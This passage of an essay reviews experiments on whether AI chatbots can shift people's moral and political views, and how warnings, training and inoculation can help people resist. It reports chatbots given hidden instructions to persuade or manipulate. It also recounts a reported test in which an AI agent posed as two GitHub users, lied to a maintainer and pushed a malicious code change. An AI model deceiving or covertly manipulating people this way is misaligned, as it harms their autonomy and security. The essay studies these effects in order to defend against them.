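Because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle, some of this could be regression to the mean. A participant who gives the manager an 8 may be in a stern mood that day, and will probably give a lower rating next time even if nobody tries to persuade her. The average rating in the control cases hardly changed, but that doesn't rule out the effect, because high ratings that drift down and low ones that drift up can cancel out in the average.

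In their supplement, Teng and colleagues compared cases with controls more fairly, high-rated with high-rated and low-rated with low-rated. Immediately after the conversations, ratings of the discussed cases had moved more than ratings of the matching controls, in both directions. This is good evidence against regression as the cause of the immediate change, but it is the easier test because people could remember the number they had given a few minutes earlier.

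The follow-up is less convincing. Over the next two weeks, the high-rated controls also fell, as regression to the mean would predict, while the high-rated cases people had discussed barely changed. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted, but the controls may have been closing the gap. If the effect lasted, the discussed cases should still have been further below their starting ratings after two weeks than the controls were below theirs, and the paper reports no test of this. The low-rated controls also drifted, but upwards, and that comparison involved only about twenty people.

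The immediate change may not have been persuasion either. People who think about almost any case for five minutes will find an argument for the other side, which could soften an extreme rating whatever the chatbot was trying to do. To rule this out, the study needed a comparison chatbot that discussed the cases without trying to change people's ratings. Lyu and colleagues' experiment does not have this weakness, because its two chatbots discussed the same dilemmas but moved people in different directions.

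Teng and colleagues also claim that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them, because they found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the one that chatted about pets. This is weak evidence, since people can notice that a friend is trying to persuade them and like him no less. Asking participants at the end what the chatbot had been trying to do would have been more informative.

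The chatbot looks manipulative because it was secretive, but a fair-minded friend might have raised the same considerations. Participants who had never thought about the manager's situation may have learned something from being asked about it. If so, the experiment recorded people reconsidering a hasty answer, though the chatbot that prompted them would have argued the opposite if they had started lower.

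### Did their values change, or their picture of the case?

The manager's case is described in a single sentence that does not explain why he promoted his relative. A participant who comes to imagine that the manager's boss pressured him will judge him less harshly, even though her standards have not changed. Something similar could happen with the car accident if a chatbot made people doubt that swerving would save the mother. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that people may reject a harmful act because they do not believe it would work, rather than because a rule forbids it.

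In *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, Baron and Goodwin (2021) made a related criticism of a later method for scoring moral dilemmas, arguing that apparent differences in people's moral inclinations may come from how they interpret ambiguous cases. *Social class and moral judgment*, a study of a different subject, suggests naming the two scores more modestly, as a tendency to maximise good outcomes and a tendency to reject harm. People can show either tendency without holding the principle that philosophers associate with it.

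A real change in someone's moral standards would probably also affect related judgements. Someone who now thinks nepotism is a serious wrong should presumably want a heavier penalty for it. Teng and colleagues asked participants how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved. Overall, the chatbot had a modest effect on their answers straight after the conversations, but the effect had disappeared two weeks later. When the researchers analysed each direction separately, the only significant change was that people whom the chatbot had pushed towards strictness wanted more punishment at the two-week follow-up, though not immediately. They point out that the chatbot's instructions concerned immorality, not punishment, and that the two judgements are partly separate. That is a fair defence, but it makes the change look narrower than the "foundational moral values" in their abstract.

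### When people ask for the verdict

In both experiments, someone had told the chatbot which view to promote. Most people who ask an AI a moral question are using an ordinary assistant and want an answer. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people use an ordinary assistant, drawing on 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the team had Claude classify the conversations and summarise the patterns.

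The researchers call a person's value judgement distorted when it does not reflect the person's own deeper values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. She knows the facts about the forest, but during a conversation with an AI she feels pressure, without realising it, to put economic needs above the environment. A person's deeper values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured how far the user was handing moral judgement over to the AI, which is easier to see. They call this the potential for value judgement distortion. The rates below are from Anthropic's own summary of the research.

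| Level | What the user does | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Sometimes asks for the AI's opinion about values but keeps the final say | 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | Regularly treats the AI as the judge of right and wrong | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | Systematically hands over moral judgement, as in "I only trust your ethical guidance" | 1 in 2,100 |

At this rate, a hundred million conversations a day would include nearly 48,000 severe cases. But the severe rate is the least reliable of the three. In a validation test, more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Moderate cases are ten times as common as severe ones, so if Claude wrongly rated 5% of them as severe, those errors would make up about half of the severe cases it reported.

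The conversations are mostly about personal situations, such as whether the user was wrong in an argument or whether their partner is manipulative. In the worrying cases, Claude called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave, without asking what the user wanted from a relationship. Users rarely pushed back. Anthropic stresses that Claude was not steering these users, because they had asked for a verdict.

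Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had led to actual harm. They found signs of false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions against the user's values in 0.018%, but none for value judgements. This is weak reassurance, because they could count a case only if the user revealed it in the same conversation, for example by expressing regret. People whose values had shifted without their noticing would not express regret, and neither would people who had changed their minds for good reasons.

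A separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate did contain some apparent cases of distorted value judgement. Users gave those conversations fewer approving ratings than average, but gave more than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. People seem to like receiving a firm moral verdict, but to think less of it if they later regret relying on it. A company that trained its assistant on the immediate ratings could end up encouraging such verdicts.

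In these rated conversations, moderate or severe potential for distortion, including distorted beliefs and actions, became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the assistant had changed, the users had changed, or only the kind of user who leaves a rating had changed. People can also hand over a judgement without their values changing. For example, someone who asks Claude whether her partner behaved badly may get the answer she would have reached on her own.

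### The case that people are hard to persuade

People have long doubted that anyone can change minds on a large scale. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday* that people are much less gullible than we tend to think, and that propaganda and advertising mostly fail unless they tell an audience what it was already inclined to believe. Lyu and colleagues give two further reasons to doubt that machines can change people's moral views. Moral judgements depend heavily on intuition and emotion, so arguments often fail to change them. People also distrust advice from algorithms, especially on moral questions, where they expect an adviser to know what suffering feels like.

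The experiments count against the strongest form of this view. People discussed moral questions with a machine that had no feelings to appeal to, and their answers moved in the direction it argued for. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the machine may even have had an advantage, because people suspect human persuaders of having an agenda. Unlike a poster or a broadcast, a chatbot can also respond to a person's particular objection. The failures of mass propaganda may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of conversation. GPT-4 has already out-argued human debaters on political questions when it had personal information about its audience.

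But both experiments used cases where persuasion was likely to be easier. Teng and colleagues chose cases that people in a pilot study had placed near the middle of the scale, to leave room for movement in either direction. Those people were unsure of their answers, with average confidence between 3.6 and 5.5 out of 9 across the eight cases. Lyu and colleagues designed their incongruent dilemmas to be hard. Changing an answer about an imaginary driver also has no consequences for the person who changes it. Someone who gives up the religion she grew up in, or stops believing that she owes her parents anything, has to explain herself to people she loves and change how she spends her time. Sceptics would expect people to resist persuasion most on beliefs like these, which neither experiment tested.

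Teng and colleagues suggest that AI may influence people more durably than other people do, because an earlier study found that conformity to others' opinions wore off within about three days. But conforming is different from hearing an argument, and their experiment didn't compare the chatbot with a human persuader. A friend who spent five minutes asking good questions about the manager might have had the same effect.

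So far, the evidence shows only that people's answers to short written cases can shift for two weeks. To find out whether an AI can change the values people live by, researchers would have to follow them for months, test them on cases they had never discussed, and watch what they do when acting on a value means losing money or a friendship. Researchers could also tell participants afterwards what the chatbot had been trying to do, and see who still stood by their new judgement. That would begin to separate people who had learned something from people who had been manipulated, which is not possible from either experiment's scores.

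However, even a temporary change in values could cause harm. If the teacher's new values faded after a month, she could not take back a gift she had already made. She could rewrite her will, but only if she was still alive and thought to look at it again.

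## What must a person be able to do to resist?

The retired teacher could have protected her values by refusing to discuss her will with anyone, but then she would have missed any good reason to change it. She needed discernment, the ability to reject bad influence while staying open to good arguments. We can use "resistance competence" to mean the abilities that let a person keep or revise their values for good reasons while someone else is trying to change them.

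In *Self, Society, and Personal Choice* (1989), the philosopher Diana Meyers argued that autonomy is a competence made up of skills such as introspection, memory, imagination, reasoning and talking with others. People use these skills to find out what they care about, decide what kind of person to be, and act on that decision. Someone can use them well at work but badly in her marriage. On this view, the teacher's values can be her own even if other people influenced them, since everyone picks up values from parents and neighbours. Her wish to continue the conversations was her own to the extent that she used these skills in forming it. That extent is hard to judge, because the adviser supplied the questions, the examples and most of the reasoning.

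To resist a capable persuader, a person would have to notice the attempt and judge arguments that might be persuasive but wrong. She would have to know her own values well enough to notice them changing, and stay unsure without adopting whatever she heard last. She would also have to know when to stop and ask someone else. The evidence on these abilities is uneven, and most of it comes from decisions about money, politics or facts.

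### Noticing an attempt

People already have some defences against manipulation. Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues argued in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that humans depend so heavily on what others tell them that they have evolved ways of checking it. They judge whether the speaker is competent and means well, and whether the claim fits what they already believe. Even three-year-olds tend to prefer information from someone who has been kind.

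An AI adviser can get past both checks. If a neighbour kept mentioning a charity, the teacher would wonder what he stood to gain. An adviser that has been patient and knowledgeable about everything else gives her much less evidence of its motives, and it would sound the same if the fund had paid for it. Checking the content works best against a claim that clashes with what she believes, but each of her adviser's ideas was only a short step from what she had accepted the week before.

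Nine experiments by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind give some idea of how much it would help to teach people what manipulation looks like. The 10,101 participants lived in Britain, the United States and India. Each considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, and gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. Some, for example, said how strongly they supported police use of live facial recognition, while others divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one.

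The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of three groups. One group read cards that favoured one side. The other two talked for at least five exchanges with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which followed hidden instructions to argue for one side. For one of these groups, the researchers also told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. For the other, they told it not to invent facts or deceive anyone. Afterwards, everyone gave their opinion again.

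The table shows how many of the people who started on the opposite side had switched by the end.

| Subject | Cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In policy and finance, the chatbot also strengthened the opinions of people who already leaned its way. The effect was largest in finance, where 17% of card readers moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, compared with 42% and 49% of those who talked to the two versions of the chatbot. In health, the version told to manipulate strengthened opinions no more often than the cards did, and the version with only a hidden goal did so less often. The chatbot sometimes affected people's actions too. About 60% of people who discussed investments with it staked bonus money on their choice,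 compared with 52% of card readers. In the policy studies, it made people more willing to sign a petition but did not clearly increase donations. In the health studies, it had no clear effect on what people did.

The researchers had another language model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and maligning a group of outsiders. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of the chatbot's replies when it was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was not. If the tactics had been spread evenly, about 84% of five-reply conversations would have contained one in the first case and about 37% in the second. Yet the share of people who switched sides was 49% in one group and 46% in the other, a difference small enough to be chance.

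Someone who had learned to reject every reply containing one of the eight tactics would therefore have accepted more than nine in ten replies from the chatbot that had only a hidden goal. That chatbot was still much more persuasive on policy than the cards. The researchers measured whether the chatbot persuaded people but didn't separate those who fell for a trick from those who heard a good reason, so this doesn't prove that it harmed anyone. In finance, talking to the chatbot may simply have helped people understand the funds.

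Some tactics may put people off. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with smaller changes of opinion, while maligning outsiders and casting doubt on institutions or the news media were correlated with larger ones. People may have noticed the appeals to guilt and resented them. The chatbot may also have turned to guilt when somebody was already resisting, in which case guilt did not cause the resistance. Akbulut and colleagues call this analysis exploratory and did not correct for the number of correlations they tested.

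Telling a model to manipulate did make a difference. In health, 55% of people switched when the chatbot had those instructions and 41% when it did not. Across the three subjects, the instructions had a statistically significant effect on three of the six measures of belief. But the researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so nobody knows whether the tactics produced the effect. Results also varied widely between India and the other two countries, so a course based on the tactics that work in the United States might prepare people in India for the wrong ones.

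Recognising the eight tactics is also difficult. The language model that searched for them was right about 95% of the time on ordinary examples, but on a set the researchers had chosen to include hard cases, it agreed with human labellers only 57% of the time. Domain experts then labelled a few of these cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the experts' agreement was 0.15 with the language model and slightly below zero with ordinary people. These few examples were deliberately difficult, but the labellers had written definitions and nobody was trying to persuade them, so their position was much easier than the teacher's.

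Participants in the policy studies also rated whether the chatbot had given them a balanced and objective perspective. It had argued for one side throughout, but its average score was 3.7 out of 5 when it had only a hidden goal. When it had instructions to manipulate, it gave more than three times as many manipulative replies and still averaged 3.5.

### Judging an argument one cannot answer

The teacher's adviser may have used none of the eight tactics. It asked her why nearness should matter, she had no good answer, and she took this as a sign that nearness does not matter. To resist this kind of mistake, she would have to judge the argument itself.

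Shah and Dai disagreed in 2018 about how reliable people's explicit reasoning is. Shah expected quick moral reactions to be badly wrong in unfamiliar circumstances, but he trusted people who reasoned slowly and explicitly to notice when they were out of their depth. Dai thought explicit reasoning often goes wrong in the short run and even over longer periods. He thought people might eventually reach the right answer this way if they had enough time and friendly people to talk to, but perhaps only the few who are especially good at it.

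Another participant in the debate thought that reflection was dangerous and that instinct protected people from its errors. A person might conclude from a grand theory of society that killing a whole class of people would bring about a golden age, yet feel instinctively that the killing is wrong. Dai did not trust instinct alone in unfamiliar situations, and he came to see instinct and reasoning as two checks. The confusion a person feels when they disagree is a warning.

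The warning does not come when a person's intuition and reasoning err in the same direction, and it does not help when she is so sure of her reasoning that she ignores her unease. Dai thought these two checks were often enough against human persuaders, but did not expect them to hold against a system that can search far more thoroughly for whatever will persuade her. Such a system could discard every argument that feels wrong to her or that she can refute, and use only the rest. Even when the warning does come, it does not tell her what to do, and she may have to decide whether to sign a will while thoroughly confused about her values.

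Christiano was less alarmed than Dai about the overall problem, but he agreed that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone's values. None of them had experiments testing these claims on moral arguments.

A little probability helps to show where Shah and Dai differ. Let *p* be the teacher's estimate, before she hears an argument, that it will be sound. Let *g* be the chance that she will have no answer if it is sound, and *b* the chance that she will have no answer if it is unsound. When she finds that she has no answer, the probability that the argument is sound becomes:

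P(sound | no answer) = *pg* ÷ (*pg* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose a friend offers the argument and she thinks it is as likely to be sound as not, so *p* is 0.5. She fails to answer 90% of her friend's sound arguments but only 30% of the unsound ones. If she can't answer this one, her estimate that it is sound should rise to 75%, which gives her a fairly good reason to change her mind. Suppose instead that a far more capable adviser offers it, and she fails to answer 95% of its sound arguments and 90% of its unsound ones. Her estimate should then rise only to 51%. These figures are invented, but in general, the better a persuader is at defending bad arguments, the less she learns from being unable to answer.

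If Shah is right, the teacher can notice that she is out of her depth, which here means noticing that *b* is high. She would only have to realise that she probably could not find a flaw in the argument if there were one, which many people seem able to do. Dai worries that a good enough persuader could also stop her from noticing by making a hard question feel easy, and she did think she understood every step.

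When *b* is close to *g*, the result depends almost entirely on *p*, and therefore on how often this adviser offers sound arguments. She then has to go back to checking the source, without most of the clues she would have about a neighbour.

### Seeing one's own values move

A person can judge each argument sensibly and still not notice that the conversation has changed what she is thinking about. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, describes a neuroscientist who asks an AI for comments on her grant proposals. She was not worried about its influence because she thought actively about the comments and felt free to reject them. Requarth points out that rejecting a bad suggestion and noticing that your sense of the problem has changed are different skills. The neuroscientist could reject every suggestion and still end up thinking about the questions the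 AI had raised. The teacher could likewise have argued with her adviser for weeks without noticing that they had both stopped mentioning the hospital.

Experience does not seem to bring this skill. Requarth describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered asking prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, yet the asking price influenced their valuations as much as the students'. Most students admitted this, while the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement. In another experiment, German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence, and the number they rolled affected their choice.

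Knowing about AI may not help either. In a study where people used ChatGPT to answer questions from the American law school admission test, those who knew more about AI were more confident in their performance but worse at judging it. Requarth chose these studies because they support his argument, and all of them concern prices, sentences or test scores. He notes that nobody has yet followed scientists who use AI in their own field to see whether their thinking shifts without their noticing. The studies still give good reason to distrust most people's test, which is to ask themselves whether they feel influenced.

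A written record is a better test. Before her first conversation, the teacher could have written down whom she wanted to help, why, and what would change her mind. Rereading it before signing the will would at least have shown her how much her views had changed. Her memory is less reliable because she would be looking back with her new values and might remember her old reasons as weaker than they were.

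She could not tell from the record whether the change was for the better. The record might also have been inaccurate from the start, because people do not always know what they value until they experience it. Shah mentioned the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had considered waterboarding an acceptable way to interrogate prisoners. Hitchens had himself waterboarded and quickly changed his mind. He must have known beforehand that it was very unpleasant, but he had not foreseen how he would judge it afterwards. If the teacher had never spent time in the hospital, or never met anyone who works for future generations, her first statement of her values might have been little more than a guess.

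### Staying unsure

If the teacher notices her values changing and cannot tell whether they should, she has to live with the uncertainty. She could fail by accepting whichever argument she heard last, which would let the order of the arguments decide what she believes. Teng and colleagues' chatbot made lenient people stricter and strict people more lenient. We would expect roughly this result if many people yielded to the latest argument, although some participants may have had good reason to reconsider a hasty answer.

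A person can be unsure and still be hard to sway. The teacher can admit that she has no answer to an argument, give it some weight, and still decline to act on it yet. She could decide to change her will only for conclusions she has held for six months, including some weeks without talking to the adviser. She might die before the six months are up, but the delay would expose a conviction that lasts only as long as someone keeps reinforcing it.

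The other way to fail is to stop listening. Dai points out that having an AI block outside messages is safe for a devout man who cares only about the glory of his god, but not for someone who is still learning.

Dai expected this to put people at a disadvantage if their values were complex and they were uncertain about morality. Uncertainty seems to matter more than complexity, since someone could care about a hundred different things, be sure about all of them, and block outside messages as readily as the devout man. But complex values are also harder to explain to the AI that does the filtering, which makes it more likely to let through a message that quietly changes one of them.

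The devout man's defence isn't perfect either. He needs facts to serve his god, and a persuader could manipulate him through those facts, for example by convincing him that his god wants something new. But he can tell his AI to block anything doubtful. He may accept losing ninety harmless messages to stop one harmful one. For someone who is still learning, though, one of those ninety might have been the best argument she would ever hear.

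The asymmetry could matter beyond individuals. Dai considered whether capable AI systems working for different people might avoid conflict by merging into one system that served all of those people. The terms would probably reflect how powerful each side was before the merger. If people with simple, fixed values had defended them better, the agreement would favour those values, whether or not they were good.

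It also gives uncertain people a reason to manipulate others. Dai said he would not want to corrupt people who broadly shared his moral outlook, but he might accept manipulating someone whose values were very likely wrong, particularly if that person was trying to manipulate him. A fanatic could use the same reasoning to justify manipulating Dai.

### Knowing when to stop and ask

Most people who are unsure of their own judgement ask somebody else. This helps only if they ask before it is too late, and ask someone whose view does not come from the same persuader. Even if the teacher does not suspect manipulation, she has three reasons, each sufficient on its own, to show the draft of her will to a friend who has not been talking to the adviser. The will gives away everything she owns, the argument concerns people who do not exist yet, and she had never thought about the subject before the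 conversations began.

This is easy to get wrong, because agreement from several people feels like independent evidence even when it has a single source. The maintainer of myNetwork, a free program for scanning computer networks, faced this problem in late July 2026. A maintainer decides which outside changes to accept into a program, and a user called miraholt31 had proposed one on GitHub, the site where the maintainer kept the code. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) describes what followed.

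Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, posted a warning that the proposed change contained hidden malware. He had found the project while looking for work to add to his portfolio. miraholt31 told the maintainer that Demir was wrong and kept asking for approval, at one point saying that some code had been left in by accident after private testing. Then a second user, lbrandt-dev, claimed to have reviewed the change independently and to want it for their own use of the program. The maintainer now had two people giving detailed reasons to accept the change and one student advising against it. The maintainer also received emails meant to trick them into giving away access to the account.

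Demir began to doubt his conclusion when both users disagreed with him. But he could test the code instead of judging who sounded more convincing. He ran it in an isolated environment where it could do no damage, used an AI model to help him examine it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer rejected the change and closed the request for security reasons.

Neither of them knew that the two users were the same AI agent. The agent was part of a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) made the case public on 4 August. Demir had assumed that he was arguing with a person. He told Reuters, in an interview that NDTV carried in *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, that the agent was "clearly lying" to him and that he had not thought an AI could lie to real developers.

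The maintainer had two advantages that the teacher lacked. Someone could test the code by running it, but no similar test shows whether a moral argument, taken in isolation, is sound. The maintainer's goal, a program that was safe to use, also stayed the same throughout the dispute. The false users attacked a belief about whether the change met that standard, not the standard itself.

Even so, the refusal depended on a student happening to look at the right project before the maintainer accepted the change. AISI found no evidence that the agents in its test had done any real harm, but judged that in several cases they had come close.

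## Do warnings and training work?

Nobody warned the retired teacher that her adviser might be trying to persuade her. Showing a notice on the screen before their first conversation would have taken almost no effort, and a fifteen-minute lesson on how such systems work would have taken only a little more. When researchers tested both, people became harder to persuade in conversation after a warning or a lesson, but warnings did not reduce the influence of an AI that suggested words while people were writing.

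### A paragraph before the conversation

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, asked some participants to read a short paragraph before talking to a chatbot. The paragraph explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can "prompt" them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

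The 3,208 participants were Americans. In the first study, 1,992 talked with GPT-4.1 about housing policy, and the chatbot used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 talked with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions, such as whether murderers should receive the death penalty. The chatbot argued against each person's starting opinion, or in a random direction if that opinion was near the middle of the scale. Across both studies, the warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%).

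A second pair of figures seems to contradict this. Without a warning, opinions moved by an average of 8.42 points on a 100-point scale, and the warnings reduced the movement by 2.06 points, about a quarter. The difference comes from the averaging. Orchinik and Rand divided their data into 32 comparisons, such as one warning on one topic. They calculated the percentage by dividing the reduction in each comparison by the shift among unwarned people in that comparison, then averaging the results. They calculated the figure in points by averaging the reductions directly.

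Suppose a warning halves the average shift in people's views in two studies, from 4 points to 2 in a large study and from 12 to 6 in a small one. If the studies count equally, the average shift without a warning is 8 points. But researchers usually give more weight to the more precise study when they average reductions. If the large study gets nine times the weight of the small one, the average reduction is 2.4 points, or only 30% of the 8-point average.

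Something like this probably happened here. The first study found a reduction of 1.81 points, and the second found one of more than 3 points. The first estimate was about three times as precise, so the usual weighting gives it about nine times the influence. The average shift of 8.42 points is also very uncertain, with an interval from 0.5 to 16.34, so dividing one average by the other means little. The percentage measures how well the warning worked against the persuader, and the points show that the typical change in opinion was small.

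The percentage may slightly understate the warning's effect. The chatbot usually argued against people's starting opinions, so some of the movement was probably regression to the mean, which a warning cannot prevent. If so, the warning removed a larger share of the movement that the chatbot caused.

In the second study, some of the warned participants also read which side the chatbot was instructed to argue for. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.23 points and the specific one by 3.50, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. The chatbot's side may already have been obvious from its first reply. But each estimate was uncertain by more than 3 points, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from the added detail.

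Telling people only that they are talking to an AI does not seem to help. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Opinions shifted by 12.6 points without any notice and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. Almost everyone in both groups knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them no new information. A third group saw the label and also read the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would take, the method it would use and the order to hide its purpose, and their opinions shifted by 6.3 points.

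The researchers had told all three groups that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy. People without the fuller notice therefore had some reason to suspect a motive, but their views still shifted twice as much as those of people who read the instructions. The third group saw the chatbot's side, its method and its order to hide its purpose all together, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered. A vague hint of bias may be easier to ignore than reading that the chatbot has been told to deceive you.

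### Fifteen minutes as a language model

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tried to teach people how language models work by having them play the part of one. In a tutorial of about fifteen minutes, participants first predicted the next word in a text, then answered questions by imitating examples, and finally chose which of two answers would earn a higher reward. These tasks are simplified versions of the main stages in training a chatbot. A comparison group watched an eleven-minute video on the history of AI.

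Each of the 274 participants then met an AI persuader that either asked for a donation to Save the Children, asked for money for no particular cause, or recommended hotels while marking some as "featured." The researchers counted people as persuaded if they agreed to pay or chose the hotel the AI was promoting. Participants knew that no real money was at stake, though the researchers asked them to behave as if the money were real.

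The tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%. These odds are the probability of being persuaded divided by the probability of not being persuaded, so the share of people who gave in fell by less than 42%. When the AI asked for money without a cause, 32.4% of the untrained participants paid, which is odds of about 0.48. If the overall effect applied in this situation, the tutorial lowered the odds to 0.28, or a probability of about 22%, and so protected about one person in ten.

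The result only just reached statistical significance (*p* = .045). The data are consistent with a reduction in the odds of anywhere from 1% to 66%, so a repeat of the experiment might find very little effect.

Fan and colleagues expected the tutorial to work by improving people's understanding of AI. Trained participants rated their own AI literacy higher, averaging 55.2 out of 70 compared with 51.4 in the other group. But literacy scores did not predict who was persuaded, so literacy did not explain the tutorial's effect. Trust in AI did not explain it either, because trust fell by similar amounts in both groups.

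Participants rated themselves, so the questionnaire may not have captured what they learned. The tutorial could also have worked as a warning. It included examples of manipulation, had participants choose persuasive messages about losing weight, and showed how chatbots use emotional appeals and personal details. If these examples made people more wary, a paragraph like Orchinik and Rand's might have done as much in thirty seconds. The history video was a poor comparison for testing this, and a third group that read only a warning would have been better.

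### When the AI suggests the next words

The worst result for warnings comes from *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). In two experiments with 2,582 people, participants wrote short essays while an AI that favoured one side of the question offered to continue their sentences. Afterwards, their opinions had moved towards that side. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) had found a similar effect with 1,506 people writing about whether social media is good for society.

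*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the newer experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. As some of them typed, an AI suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing tab. Their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's side, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote alone. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions.

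In the second experiment, researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people several weeks before they wrote, to see how far each person's views moved. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Before writing, some participants read a warning that the suggestions were biased, and others learned of the bias right after writing. Neither group's opinions shifted detectably less than those of people who were told nothing about the bias.

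Most users did not notice the bias. They described the AI as reasonable and balanced, and denied that it had influenced their thinking. Williams-Ceci and her colleagues had assumed that people were influenced largely because they had not noticed the bias, so they expected warnings to work. The warnings failed, which suggests that knowing about the bias is not enough to prevent its influence.

### Why a warning might work in one case and not the other

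People can more easily argue back when a chatbot is open about trying to persuade them. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, those who knew the chatbot's purpose reported arguing back more, in their minds or in the conversation. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found something similar in transcripts. They warned some of their 2,144 American participants that ChatGPT was biased against their political party. Those who saw the strongest warning wrote more and disputed more of what the chatbot said.

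Someone writing an essay has no opponent. She reads a suggested phrase as a possible ending to her own sentence, and she can reject it without thinking of a reply. If she accepts it, the argument becomes part of an essay she thinks of as hers. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found some evidence for this explanation when they showed another group the same arguments as a plain list, and the list influenced that group less. But they did not test whether a warning would have protected the people who read the list, which would have been the most direct way to find out whether writing makes warnings ineffective.

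Psychologists have several explanations for how writing something can change a person's mind. A woman who has just defended the death penalty in an essay may adjust her opinion to fit it because the mismatch is uncomfortable. She may infer from the essay that she must have favoured the death penalty all along. Or the arguments for it may be fresher in her memory. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not distinguish between these explanations. The remedy depends on which is right. If the trouble is memory, for instance, asking writers to list arguments for the other side might help more than a warning about bias.

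The warnings also differed in wording. Orchinik and Rand told people that a model could have motives, while Williams-Ceci and colleagues told them that the suggestions were biased. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found with their two notices that wording can matter. But DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning was also about bias, and it reduced the chatbot's influence by 28%, perhaps because the bias was against the reader's own side. A notice that ChatGPT had some bias, which its makers tried to correct, protected people less.

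Timing is another possible explanation, and Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear alongside each biased suggestion. But Orchinik and Rand's warning worked even though people read it only before the conversation, so timing cannot be the whole explanation unless writing makes people forget warnings faster. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents a tool that highlights manipulative language in a conversation as it appears and keeps a running summary of the tactics and hidden incentives. However, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026), brain-imaging research suggests that people tend to disregard warnings that interrupt them in the middle of another task.

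The experiments used different models, topics and ways of measuring opinion, and none of them gave the same warning both to people talking with an AI and to people writing with one. Orchinik and Rand included the death penalty among their topics, as did Williams-Ceci and colleagues, so it would not be hard to design a matching pair of experiments.

The result is a reason to be careful with one of the better defences against slow influence, writing down one's values before taking advice. If the teacher had written that record with an AI completing her sentences, the record itself might have leaned towards the fund.

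### Practising against weak arguments

A warning tells people that they may face an attempt to persuade them. Inoculation also gives them practice in answering it. The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. If people meet a weakened form of an argument and learn how to answer it, they should cope better with a stronger form later.

*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) describes the two parts of McGuire's theory. The person has to feel a threat, which means realising that her view is open to attack, and she has to work through the counterarguments in advance. McGuire found that this protected people better than a supportive defence, which only gives them more reasons for what they already believe.

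His early experiments used beliefs that hardly anyone had heard disputed, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. He thought these beliefs were fragile because nobody had ever needed to defend them. The teacher had likewise never needed to defend her belief that people owe most to those near them. If a friend had shown her a brief, weak case for the far future a year earlier and discussed the usual replies, her adviser's first question would have been familiar, and she might have had an answer.

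But the same practice would have protected her belief if it had been false. A religious sect can inoculate its members by showing them weak versions of outsiders' objections. This preserves whatever values a person starts with, and it can make them less willing to listen to a good argument if they have already heard a bad version of it.

Later researchers moved from particular arguments to the techniques that many misleading messages share, an approach they call prebunking. In the game *Bad News*, players learn these techniques by using them in the role of someone spreading misinformation. In a field experiment, researchers ran 90-second videos about techniques such as scapegoating and false dichotomies in YouTube's ad slots. The campaign reached about 5.4 million users, at roughly five cents a view. Researchers quizzed viewers within a day and found that they had become better at recognising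 the techniques. This training teaches people to spot manipulation but leaves them free to change their minds about anything for other reasons.

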